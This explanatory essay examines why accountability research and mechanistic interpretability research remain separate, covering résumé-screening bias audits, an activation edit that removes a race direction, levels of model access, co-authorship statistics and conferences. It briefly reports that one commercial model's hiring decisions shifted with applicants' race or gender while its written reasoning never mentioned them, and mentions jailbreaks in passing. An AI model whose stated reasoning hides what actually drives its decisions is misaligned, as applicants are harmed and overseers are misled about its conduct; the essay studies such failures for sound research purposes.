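# Why accountability research and model-internals research have remained separate

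## The two research traditions and the five proposed causes of their separation

Accountability research tests AI systems for unfair, unlawful or harmful treatment of people, and examines who must answer for it. It borrows much from social science and law, and its main venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018. Model-internals research studies the numbers inside a trained model to learn how the model produces its behaviour. Its best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the causal mechanisms inside a neural network. The same name is used for the community that formed around that work. Researchers in the two traditions often examine the same models, and sometimes the same failures, but they seldom work together. Observers have proposed five institutional causes for this separation. A rival explanation is that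 neither tradition has much need of the other.

### One model, two sets of questions

Suppose an employer has a language model read résumés and decide whom to invite to interview. An accountability researcher starts with the applicants and asks whether the model invites equally qualified people at different rates depending on their race or sex. The usual way to find out is an audit study, a method older than language models. In the audit studies that Kun (2025) describes in *Can AI be Accountable?*, two testers who match in everything except, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers repeat this many times to see whether a pattern of unequal treatment appears. In hiring, résumés can replace the testers. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) follows a well-known experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out identical résumés under different names,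 but gives the pairs of résumés to a language model.

Such tests need no theory of how the model works. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers fourteen models, with more than 24,000 paired postings for each, and its results suggest that bias is not a fixed trait. Among OpenAI's models, the gap favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024. By 2026 there was no significant gap. The test shows that the behaviour changed but does not explain why.

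*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) lists Title VII of the Civil Rights Act among the US statutes on discrimination and cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Several areas of discrimination law also raise the question of whether there was a "less discriminatory alternative", meaning another procedure that would have served the employer's purpose with less disparity. Claimants struggle to prove that one existed when they know far less about the system than its owner does. Kun defines an agent as accountable to a forum, such as a regulator, only if the forum can request information, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. Under that definition, even a perfect explanation of the screening model would not make the employer or the vendor accountable if nobody could penalise them.

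A model-internals researcher begins with the model. Its weights are the values that training fixes, and they are the same for every applicant. Its activations are the values it computes as it processes a particular résumé and produces an answer. The researcher asks where the applicant's race appears in those activations, whether the model uses it in its decision, and what happens to the decision if someone removes it.

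Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, put both sets of questions to the same kind of system. They first tested the models from outside and found almost no gap between groups when the prompts were short and artificial and included an instruction not to discriminate. They then added realistic details: a company's name and location, text from its careers page, and sometimes an order to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white and female over male applicants. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. On 63 résumés, the decision of one commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed with the demographic signal, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

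The second half of the study went inside. At each layer of the network, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations over inputs about white people and over inputs about Black people. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to unit length, gave them a "race direction" u. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups along u. While the model read a new résumé, they replaced each activation vector v with

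v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This moves every applicant to the same neutral point on the race direction and leaves the rest of v unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, usually below 1, while scores on a general test of knowledge dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The edit worked on real résumés even though the directions came from a small synthetic dataset, and it still worked when only a college affiliation hinted at race. They ran it on four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and tested the commercial models only through their inputs and outputs.

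The outside test revealed the gap without any of these methods. The edit does not establish whether an employer broke the law last year, but it offers a way to fix the gap that seems more robust than telling the model to be fair, at least for the two races and two genders in the study.

### Audits, probes and levels of access

An audit is a structured test of an AI system against stated criteria, by its developer or by an outsider. For the hiring model the criterion might be the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions or selection rates:

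gap = |P(interview | group A) − P(interview | group B)|

A small gap does not settle whether the system is fair. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the same data can lead to different conclusions under different definitions of fairness.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from another model's outputs or activations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the process formally. The auditor gathers information S from the target model, then uses examples with known answers to train a function h so that h(S) approximates the property of interest. For the hiring model, an auditor could remove the names from a set of résumés and train a probe to recover race from the activations. Success would show that the activations contain information about race, but not whether the model acts on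 it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, urges caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone.

How far a researcher can go with either tool depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main levels. Black-box access lets a researcher only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough for the name-swap test. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model, such as some activations or the probability it gave to each possible next word. For example, a model might answer "No" to both versions of a résumé but give "Yes" a probability of 45 per cent under one name and 20 per cent under the other, a difference the outputs don't show. White-box access lets a researcher inspect and run experiments on weights,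 activations and gradients (a gradient measures how a small change in one number would change the output), and is needed to edit the race direction. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, source code and documentation, which an investigator could have without access to the model itself.

Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places it under grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places it under outside-the-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers a deployer's logs, prompts and configuration but not the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues use a finer scale, which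 runs from the final answer, through the raw score behind it, to the hidden layers one at a time.

How much access researchers have to a model tends to depend on their institutional role. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's internal teams may see everything, while outside researchers often have only black-box interaction, except with partly open models such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. *Frontier AI Auditing* states that outsiders depend on the developer's discretion for access to other models.

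### What each proposed cause predicts

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, attribute a closely related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics research, to separate conferences, funding streams and academic departments. The other two causes usually proposed are restricted access to model weights and different standards of evidence. All five would make joint papers rare, so counting joint papers cannot show which causes are responsible. That requires comparing places or periods in which one barrier was lower while the others remained.

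One proposed cause is that the two traditions have separate conferences. If this keeps them apart, researchers who begin to attend the same meeting should go on to work together more often than similar researchers who do not. Accountability conferences should also be less likely to accept internals papers about discrimination than equally good papers that use outside tests. It would count against the explanation if a shared venue left collaboration unchanged, or if accountability conferences readily accepted internals papers. There is at least one example of such acceptance, since Casper and colleagues published their case for deeper access at FAccT. Separate conferences may also be a result of the separation rather than its cause, because people with different interests tend to found different conferences.

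Of the five proposed causes, restricted access to weights yields the most specific predictions. If it is the main cause, combined work should cluster on open-weight models and grow after each major release of one. Developers' own staff, who already have white-box access, should also do more of it than outsiders. If the traditions are just as far apart on models that anyone can download, access cannot be the main cause. It might still limit which systems joint work can cover, even if it doesn't determine whether such work happens, because accountability researchers usually want to study a specific product, such as one that rejected an applicant, and an open-weight model is only a stand-in for it.

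The third proposal is that the two sides do not accept each other's evidence. Roytburg and Miller describe the empirical standards of the neighbouring fields of AI safety and AI ethics as almost entirely disjoint. For the hiring model, this would mean that a regulator or fairness reviewer is unmoved by a race direction because it identifies no injured applicant, while an interpretability reviewer is unmoved by a 12-point gap because it identifies no mechanism. Peer reviews and rulings should then contain these objections explicitly. Evidence against the proposal would be findings that one tradition accepts from the other without recasting them in its own terms, or disputes about evidence that are as intense within each tradition as between them. The dispute over definitions of fairness is an example of such a dispute within a tradition.

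Funders could separate the traditions by paying for one and not the other. Calls for proposals would then name the methods or harms of a single tradition, and researchers would change topics when their funding changed. Funders here include employers, because private-sector research teams strongly influence interpretability, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* observes. A funder that supports both kinds of work and still gets no joint projects would be evidence against this cause. The hiring study slightly complicates this explanation, because it is at least one case in which safety money paid for fairness research. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge a grant from Open Philanthropy, which is better known in this field for backing AI safety, and Marks works at the AI developer Anthropic.

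Training is the hardest cause to isolate because doctoral students acquire their field's methods, conferences and standards of proof together. If training matters independently, people trained in both fields should write far more than their share of the joint work, and new joint programmes should produce more of these people than they attract from elsewhere. If mixed teams do equally well without a member trained in both, training becomes a much weaker explanation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) leaves open whether the tension between ethics and safety comes more from inherited disciplinary differences than from disagreement about values, and how much funding contributes.

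### The possibility that little is lost

All five proposed causes rest on the assumption that the two traditions would otherwise work together. They might not, because they do different jobs, like surgeons and health economists, who also write few papers together. A competent researcher can measure whether a model rejects more women than men without finding the circuit responsible.

The division-of-labour hypothesis predicts that adding one tradition's methods to the other's work will seldom change the conclusion or the remedy, and that collaboration will stay rare even where access, money and venues are available. Cases where one tradition missed something the other's methods could have caught would be evidence against it.

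Early evidence suggests that the value of access to a model's internals depends on the auditor's question. In simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that extra data and computing power helped more than access to internals when the task was to estimate a fairness gap. Access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both results come from small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so applying them to commercial language models requires caution. Still, they suggest that the division of labour is defensible when the task is measurement and nobody is trying to deceive the auditor, but much less so when the audited company has a motive to cheat. The hiring study points to a second weakness in this division, because work on the model's internals contributed to the remedy.

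Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call a tidy split of this kind "compartmentalized coexistence". They say it lets groups form coalitions without first settling their differences, but problems that sit between the groups get neglected, and each group rediscovers what the other already knew. Even this distant recognition is rare in their corpus, where they class 95.4 per cent of papers as disengaged from the other field. Either a sensible division of labour or five effective barriers would produce a figure like that.

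### "Ethics" and "safety" as stand-ins

That figure compares "AI ethics" with "AI safety", as most of the available measurements do, rather than accountability research with model-internals research. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, calls both terms fuzzy and overlapping. Roughly, he writes, AI ethics addresses the more incremental effects of present-day AI, and AI safety puts more weight on the transformative consequences of future AI, including existential risk. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, reject the opposition as a false binary. Even if the opposition holds, it sorts researchers by the harms they worry about, whereas the line between accountability and internals research has more to do with what they examine.

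Much internals work has had no safety motive. Barez and colleagues trace it to Minsky and Papert's 1969 study of what particular networks could and could not represent, and to Elman's 1991 analysis of a small network processing sentences word by word. The researchers who made probes popular in the 2010s wanted to know whether a layer's activations contained syntactic categories or sentence length. Many current studies, however, cite safety as their motive.

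Much safety work does not examine model internals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled papers by the remedies they propose, and only about one in seven labels on their safety list falls under mechanistic interpretability. Robustness methods account for considerably more. Their ethics list also includes applied mechanistic interpretability, with 78 labels. Both fields propose audits. The ethics list has 153 labels for internal and external audits, and the safety list has 150 for risk assessments and audits.

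Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, and their lists come closer to the distinction between model-internals and accountability research, with "mechanistic interpretability" under safety and "algorithmic audit" under ethics. But their scheme counts a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) as safety even if the study involved only typing into a chat window. The measured gap could therefore be too large or too small. Disputes over extinction risk would widen it without keeping auditors from examining a model's weights, while a paper by a fairness researcher and a jailbreak specialist would narrow it even if neither had studied a model's internals.

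## What co-authorship and citation data show

Roytburg and Miller made the first large-scale attempt to measure the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. This indicates a strong separation, but the calculation has no category for authors who work on both sides, who make up about half of the authors in the network.

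### Building the network

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language), and three, including FAccT, specialise in ethics or safety. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms narrowed the collection to 11,831 papers. Roytburg and Miller then used a language model to screen titles and abstracts, and kept the 6,442 papers whose main contribution was in safety or ethics.

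The second filter was necessary because the keyword search let in many irrelevant papers. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled by hand, the search found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41 and 56 per cent. The language model used as the second filter did much better, and two human annotators agreed with it in 109 and 113 of 120 cases.

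Roytburg and Miller used the keywords to label papers "safety" or "ethics". Each paper's score was the share of its matched terms that were safety terms, so a paper with only safety terms scored 1 and a paper with only ethics terms scored 0. They called papers with either of these scores "pure" and papers with scores in between "mixed". They scored authors the same way, pooling each author's papers.

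| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

In the author network, a link joins two people who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller left out the 16,126 authors with only one paper in the collection, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Their results therefore describe established researchers better than newcomers.

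### The 83.1 per cent figure

Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both group figures because a link between a safety author and an ethics author lowers the figure for each group but counts only once in the total.

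Let S be the number of links between two safety authors, E the number between two ethics authors, and X the number that cross. Then

S / (S + X) = 0.735

E / (E + X) = 0.682

For every 100 links that cross, there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The overall homophily is then

(S + E) / (S + E + X) = 491 / 591 = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, with no share left over for links to mixed authors. The same formula also reproduces all ten overall figures in Roytburg and Miller's homophily table to within about a tenth of a point, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The calculation evidently used two groups rather than three.

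It is less clear how Roytburg and Miller treated the mixed authors. At least some of them must have been in the two groups, because about 17 per cent of the links cross. Two people who have written together share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both of their scores, so someone with only safety terms cannot have written with someone who has only ethics terms. Mixed authors were perhaps sorted by whichever kind of term they used more, though Roytburg and Miller do not describe such a step. They may also have dropped some mixed authors' links. Dropping all of them would have limited the figure to a small part of the network, since only about 24 per cent of all possible pairs of authors (0.49 × 0.49) consist of two pure authors.

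The separation between the two groups is still strong. To see how strong, suppose that every author kept the same number of links but chose partners without regard to group. Each link has two ends. Safety authors hold 2 × 277 + 100 = 654 of them and ethics authors hold 2 × 214 + 100 = 528, or 55.3 and 44.7 per cent. The expected homophily is

0.553² + 0.447² ≈ 51%

The 83 per cent should be compared with the 51 per cent expected under random mixing. Random mixing would make about 49 per cent of these links cross, and the actual share, 17 per cent, is about a third of that.

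If authors drew their papers at random from the collection, an author with two papers would have a 59 per cent chance of being mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), and one with three would have an 81 per cent chance. The observed share of mixed authors is 51 per cent, so authors do specialise, but many have published on both sides of the keyword divide. Not all of them connect the two traditions, since one paper on "distributional shift" and another on "deepfakes" would be enough to make an author mixed.

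### Chains of co-authors

Two authors who have never written a paper together may still be connected through a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs were connected by a given number of links, or "hops", or fewer.

| Maximum hops | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

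With the actual labels, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five hops. Chance alone would produce 21.5 per cent, the figure found when the labels were shuffled among the authors and the network was left unchanged. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than the difference in direct collaboration.

Part of the apparent distance between the fields comes from sparse collaboration within ethics. Within five hops, an ethics author is more likely to reach a given safety author than another ethics author. At seven hops, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair is no longer significant.

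Mixed authors probably account for some of the shortfall too. If the groups in the table are the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, then pure authors reach each other within five hops about 18.6 per cent of the time. That is well below 21.5 per cent, presumably because mixed authors are better connected and the shuffle gives their positions to pure authors. On this reading, the division between safety and ethics accounts for only about 1.7 points of the 4.6-point shortfall.

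### Bridge authors

Roytburg and Miller argue that the connection between safety and ethics depends on very few bridge authors, researchers whose co-authorships connect two otherwise separate groups. They traced the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the authors with the most co-authors. For comparison, they again used the shuffled labels, along with a network in which they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same.

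| Share of safety–ethics shortest paths through the best-connected authors | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1 per cent, about 46 people, account for 58 per cent of the paths, but they would account for 52.9 per cent even if the safety and ethics labels meant nothing. The split between safety and ethics therefore explains about 5 points of the concentration among the top 1 per cent, and less than 2 points among the top 5 per cent. Most of the concentration reflects the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody, whatever they study. In the abstract of their July 2026 version, Roytburg and Miller attribute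 more than 85 per cent of the bridging to 5 per cent of papers, although the table counts authors.

The same caution applies to the claim that the connection is fragile. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 5 per cent fell by 37 points, compared with 39 points when the labels were shuffled. The share through the top 1 per cent dropped to zero after they removed 100 authors, but it also did in both comparison networks, most likely because the removals had taken out the people being counted.

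The other removal test supports the idea better. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent, so the share of direct links between the groups falls from about 17 to about 9 per cent. Well-connected authors therefore have a disproportionate share of these links. The effect is weaker in a second network, which links papers that share an author. There, homophily rises from 71.2 to 74.7 per cent.

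Safety research on its own also depends on a few people. A group of doctoral students in social science built a co-authorship network from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to a single connected component. Fewer than a tenth had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of the top quarter of authors by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than the leading universities.

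The students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists that people in the field had recommended, so the network shows the field's canon and may exaggerate how closely knit the field is. It also has no comparison group from accountability research. It is useful here as a reason not to treat a handful of brokers as evidence of a divide, because brokers also appear where nobody has proposed a divide.

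### What the "safety" label covers

Many of the "safety" authors were working on something else, which limits what these findings show about model-internals research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and matched 4,317 of them to papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection. The two classifications agreed on 81.1 per cent of the ethics papers. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, only 27.3 per cent met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, which centres on highly capable systems and the risks of misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Another 31.0 per cent concerned the reliability of ordinary models, and 32.1 per cent were general machine learning.

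The label is so broad that the 83.1 per cent figure is weak evidence about whether interpretability researchers work with auditors. Neither definition is wrong, though, and robustness has long been a safety topic.

Silva and Oduro come closer to that question because they recorded each paper's methods. Of the 2,182 papers they confirmed as safety research, 37.6 per cent (about 820) analysed model internals and 0.4 per cent (about 9) included an audit. Of 4,226 ethics papers, 2.2 per cent (about 93) analysed model internals and 4.9 per cent (about 207) included an audit.

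Part of this contrast follows from the coding rules. Silva and Oduro assigned interpretability work to safety whenever it offered general insight into how models represent or reason, and assigned work on explanations for affected people to ethics. But the rules do not determine whether an abstract mentions harm. Interpretability is the largest topic in their safety group, with 761 papers, and only 2 per cent of those abstracts mention harm to people or social groups. The share is 46 per cent for safety papers on auditing and third-party evaluation, though there are only 13 such papers.

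Silva and Oduro did not study co-authorship, and Roytburg and Miller did not separate interpretability from the rest of safety, so neither study shows how often interpretability and auditing researchers write together. A next step would be to trace co-authorship between the people who wrote the interpretability papers and those who wrote the 178 papers that Silva and Oduro list under auditing.

Anyone measuring co-authorship or citations between the two fields would have to decide whom to count as an interpretability researcher. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), whether a paper is "mechanistic interpretability" in the narrow cultural sense depends on who wrote it rather than on its methods or aims, and an older NLP community studies the same kinds of model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic". A search for the full phrase would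 therefore miss much research on model internals, while a search for "interpretability" alone would merge two communities that may differ in how closely they work with auditors.

### Shared conferences and the question of cause

The two fields remain apart despite considerable overlap in their topics, and Roytburg and Miller conclude from this that the barriers to integration are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". Their data cannot establish this, since any of the five proposed causes, or no need for integration, would leave the same gaps in a co-authorship network. The results also pool six years, so they cannot show whether the fields moved closer after a new conference began or an open-weight model came out.

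Silva and Oduro's counts by conference are some evidence against the proposal that separate conferences keep the fields apart. Of the papers in their collection, 97.1 per cent of those on safety and 65.8 per cent of those on ethics appeared at general machine-learning and NLP conferences, so most ethics research is already in the same proceedings as safety research. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in the collection.

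Machine-learning conferences seldom publish work on governance, participation and accountability, which is much more common at FAccT and its sister conference AIES. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,286 main-track papers in 2025, so two researchers can publish there in the same year without hearing of each other.

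### Citations and influence without co-authorship

Citations show some of the influence that researchers have on people they never write with. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) analysed the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. It used an algorithm to divide this citation network into clusters of papers that cite each other more than they cite papers elsewhere.

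Explainability formed one of the ten largest clusters. It was similar in size to the cluster on fairness and machine learning but had weaker ties to the rest of the network. FAccT had a substantial body of research on explaining models from early on, but it was somewhat separate from the conference's main work. When Laufer and colleagues coded the papers by hand, they found that 69 per cent dealt with fairness and 26 per cent with transparency. Explainability was the most common subtopic within transparency.

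Most of this was probably not model-internals research. The most-cited paper in the explainability cluster is by Ribeiro and colleagues. They are known for explaining a prediction by varying the input and observing the output, which requires only black-box access. The study's coverage also ends in 2021, before much of the growth in mechanistic interpretability, and both of its citation databases were incomplete.

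The cluster also complicates the co-authorship figures. Roytburg and Miller's keyword list places "explainability" under safety, so a FAccT author who wrote one paper on explaining credit decisions and another on racial bias could count as mixed, and appear to link accountability research to safety, despite having worked only in the accountability community.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people affiliated with the conference. Respondents gave an average score of 3.95 out of 5 for how much it had exposed them to ideas from other disciplines. They gave a lower score, 3.11, for how reviewers from many disciplines had affected the quality of peer review. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the scores may not be representative.

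In NLP, interpretability research has influence well beyond its own specialists. For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Most citations to papers on interpretability and analysis came from papers on other topics. By median betweenness, interpretability and analysis ranked second among the conference tracks, behind only large language models. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. Of all respondents, 72 per cent called interpretability research very important for work on bias, the highest share among the five areas in the question.

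This is the best sign in any of these studies that one field can influence another without co-authorship. A large qualification is that the category includes any paper that seeks a deeper understanding of a model's behaviour or its inner workings. Mosbach and colleagues note that many new methods for reducing bias cite datasets that test models for stereotypes. Those datasets measure a model's behaviour from outside, so a bias researcher who uses one may not have learned anything from research on internals.

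Conference data also omit much of the relevant work. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, and Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their network leaves out mechanistic interpretability research published on blogs and forums. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly filled this gap by adding preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They also used a language model to search the full texts for any reference to the other field, an easier criterion to meet than co-authorship. Even so, 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never mentioned the other field, and most of those that did mentioned it only in passing.

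The few papers that engaged with the other field or tried to integrate the two were mainly about values and governance. Depending on the kind of engagement, between 3 and 10 per cent of these papers proposed methods for transparency, explainability or interpretability, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. The groups are small, and the individual differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the pattern holds, though, more exchange between ethics and safety research could raise every measure of contact between the fields without bringing auditors any closer to the study of model internals.

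## How conferences, publishing habits and training routes formed

Accountability researchers held a workshop at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, in 2014 and went on to found their own conference. Mechanistic interpretability researchers formed a community online, held their first workshop at a big machine-learning conference in 2024, and held one at NeurIPS in 2025. The two groups were already separate when separate conferences began, so the conferences cannot have caused the separation.

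### From a workshop to FAccT

The 2014 workshop was called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. Some of its organisers helped start a stand-alone conference in 2018, first called FAT* and later FAccT. The ACM, a professional society for computing, took it on in 2019.

FAccT has tried to serve several disciplines. FAccT (2024) announced a "big tent" as the main goal for the following year's meeting, and the programme chairs of FAccT (2025) came from computer science, philosophy and law. Submissions rose from 725 in 2024 to 812 in 2025. FAccT (2026) received 985 and accepted 325. Of the accepted papers, 115 listed "evaluations and evaluation practices" as their main area and 32 listed system development and deployment. The other 178, or 55 per cent, were mainly about people's experiences with computing systems, power, law and policy, or moral and political philosophy.

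Reviewing submissions from several disciplines together is difficult. The 2025 chairs wrote detailed guides for authors and reviewers, partly because computer scientists are used to this kind of conference review and people from other disciplines often are not. Reviewers reached no clear consensus on 150 papers, and at least one chair had to examine each of those. The chairs also used six "focus areas" to match papers with reviewers, but more than half of the submissions carried the evaluations label, so it did little to identify the expertise a paper needed. An audit that edits a model's activations and a statistical audit of its outputs would both fit under that label, although they need different reviewers. In 2026 the matching also used reviewers' publications.

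### From blog posts to machine-learning workshops

Mechanistic interpretability began in an industry lab. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the name to Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and to the Circuits thread, a series of articles he and colleagues published on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Most interpretability research on images at the time used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of a network's internal circuits from this work. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, where they began the Transformer Circuits thread in 2021 and turned from images to language.

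The NLP community was already studying the internals of language models. It had held its first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and the ACL conference had added an interpretability track in 2020. The newcomers mostly did not join this community. Many had come from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning entirely, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them could reduce it. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication altogether because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities.

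As a result, many NLP researchers did not know that a second community was working on the same problems. Those who did complained that it kept rediscovering their results. Saphra and Wiegreffe write largely from the older community's side and rely on social media posts for much of the friction they describe, but the publishing habits are not in dispute. They focus on the distance from NLP and say little about accountability research. The same habits would also have hidden the work from auditors, since a lawyer or sociologist had even less reason than an NLP researcher to read an alignment forum.

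At least one of the forgotten precedents concerned discrimination. Activation patching, a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which of them change the output. A popular 2022 guide to the field by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year. As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, Vig and colleagues were among those who had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Vig and colleagues were studying gender bias in language models. A newcomer who learnt the technique from the guide would not have found out that one of its first uses was on a question accountability researchers care about.

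The mechanistic interpretability community began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, and its first academic workshop was at ICML in 2024. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), one organiser's announcement on the Alignment Forum, described the event as a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. All four invited speakers were machine-learning researchers. A second workshop took place at NeurIPS in 2025 and a third at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the 2025 workshop. ACM expected more than 500 at the whole of FAccT that year (*World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens*, 2025). The workshop had an advantage, since thousands of people were already at NeurIPS and could walk in, but mechanistic interpretability clearly no longer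 depends on forums for an audience.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability researchers prefer general machine-learning conferences and new workshops of their own. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, publicly invited them to submit to NLP venues, and the 2023 workshop put some of them on a panel to discuss the divide, with limited success. NLP interpretability researchers use nearly the same methods and still had to campaign for these papers, so FAccT could hardly expect to receive many without asking.

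### The latest calls for papers

The call for the 2027 FAccT conference set a paper deadline of 3 November 2026. The most recent call in model-internals research is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). Conferences and workshops serve different purposes, so some of the contrast between these two would exist in any pair of fields.

| | FAccT 2027 | Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML 2026 |
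|---|---|---|
| Topics | Social and technical aspects of computing, from audits and law to labour and philosophy | All aspects of mechanistic interpretability, including methods, applications and theory |
| Length | Up to 14 pages, plus references | 4 or 9 pages at the previous workshop |
| Archival status | Full paper in the proceedings, or an abstract only | Non-archival |
| Reviewers | Typically three, plus an area chair, all with reviewing experience | Volunteers |
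| Submission to final decision | 20 weeks, with a first decision after 7 | 5 weeks |
| Submission to presentation | 33 weeks | 9 weeks |

Both calls allow work that combines the two traditions. FAccT lists interpretability, audits and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" among its topics, but it rules out work without "deep engagement with the social components" of computing and work on purely hypothetical concerns. The first rule would exclude a paper that only located a "race direction" in a model, and the second would probably exclude one on whether some future model might deceive its overseers. Karvonen and Marks's hiring study should pass both tests because it measures how a model treats applicants. It would also suit the workshop, whose organisers invited any work that helps researchers use a network's internal states to understand it (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025).

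Reviewers may be a bigger obstacle than topics. According to its August 2025 update, the 2025 workshop sought reviewers who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper. FAccT draws reviewers from computing, law and the social sciences, and requires all authors to sign up as possible reviewers. Both venues therefore recruit many reviewers from their own contributors. A workshop reviewer may be able to spot a faulty activation edit but not know whether the chosen measure of discrimination is relevant in court, while a FAccT reviewer could easily be able to judge the measure but miss the faulty edit.

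The rules on publishing elsewhere also differ. FAccT (2026) bars papers under review at another conference or journal, with a few exceptions. The workshop takes work at any stage, including papers already accepted for the main ICML conference. A team whose paper got into FAccT in April 2026 could apparently also have submitted it to the workshop by the 8 May deadline, then presented it in Montréal in June and Seoul in July. Few internals researchers have much reason to do this, because with a paper at ICML itself they can have a formal publication and a specialist audience on the same trip.

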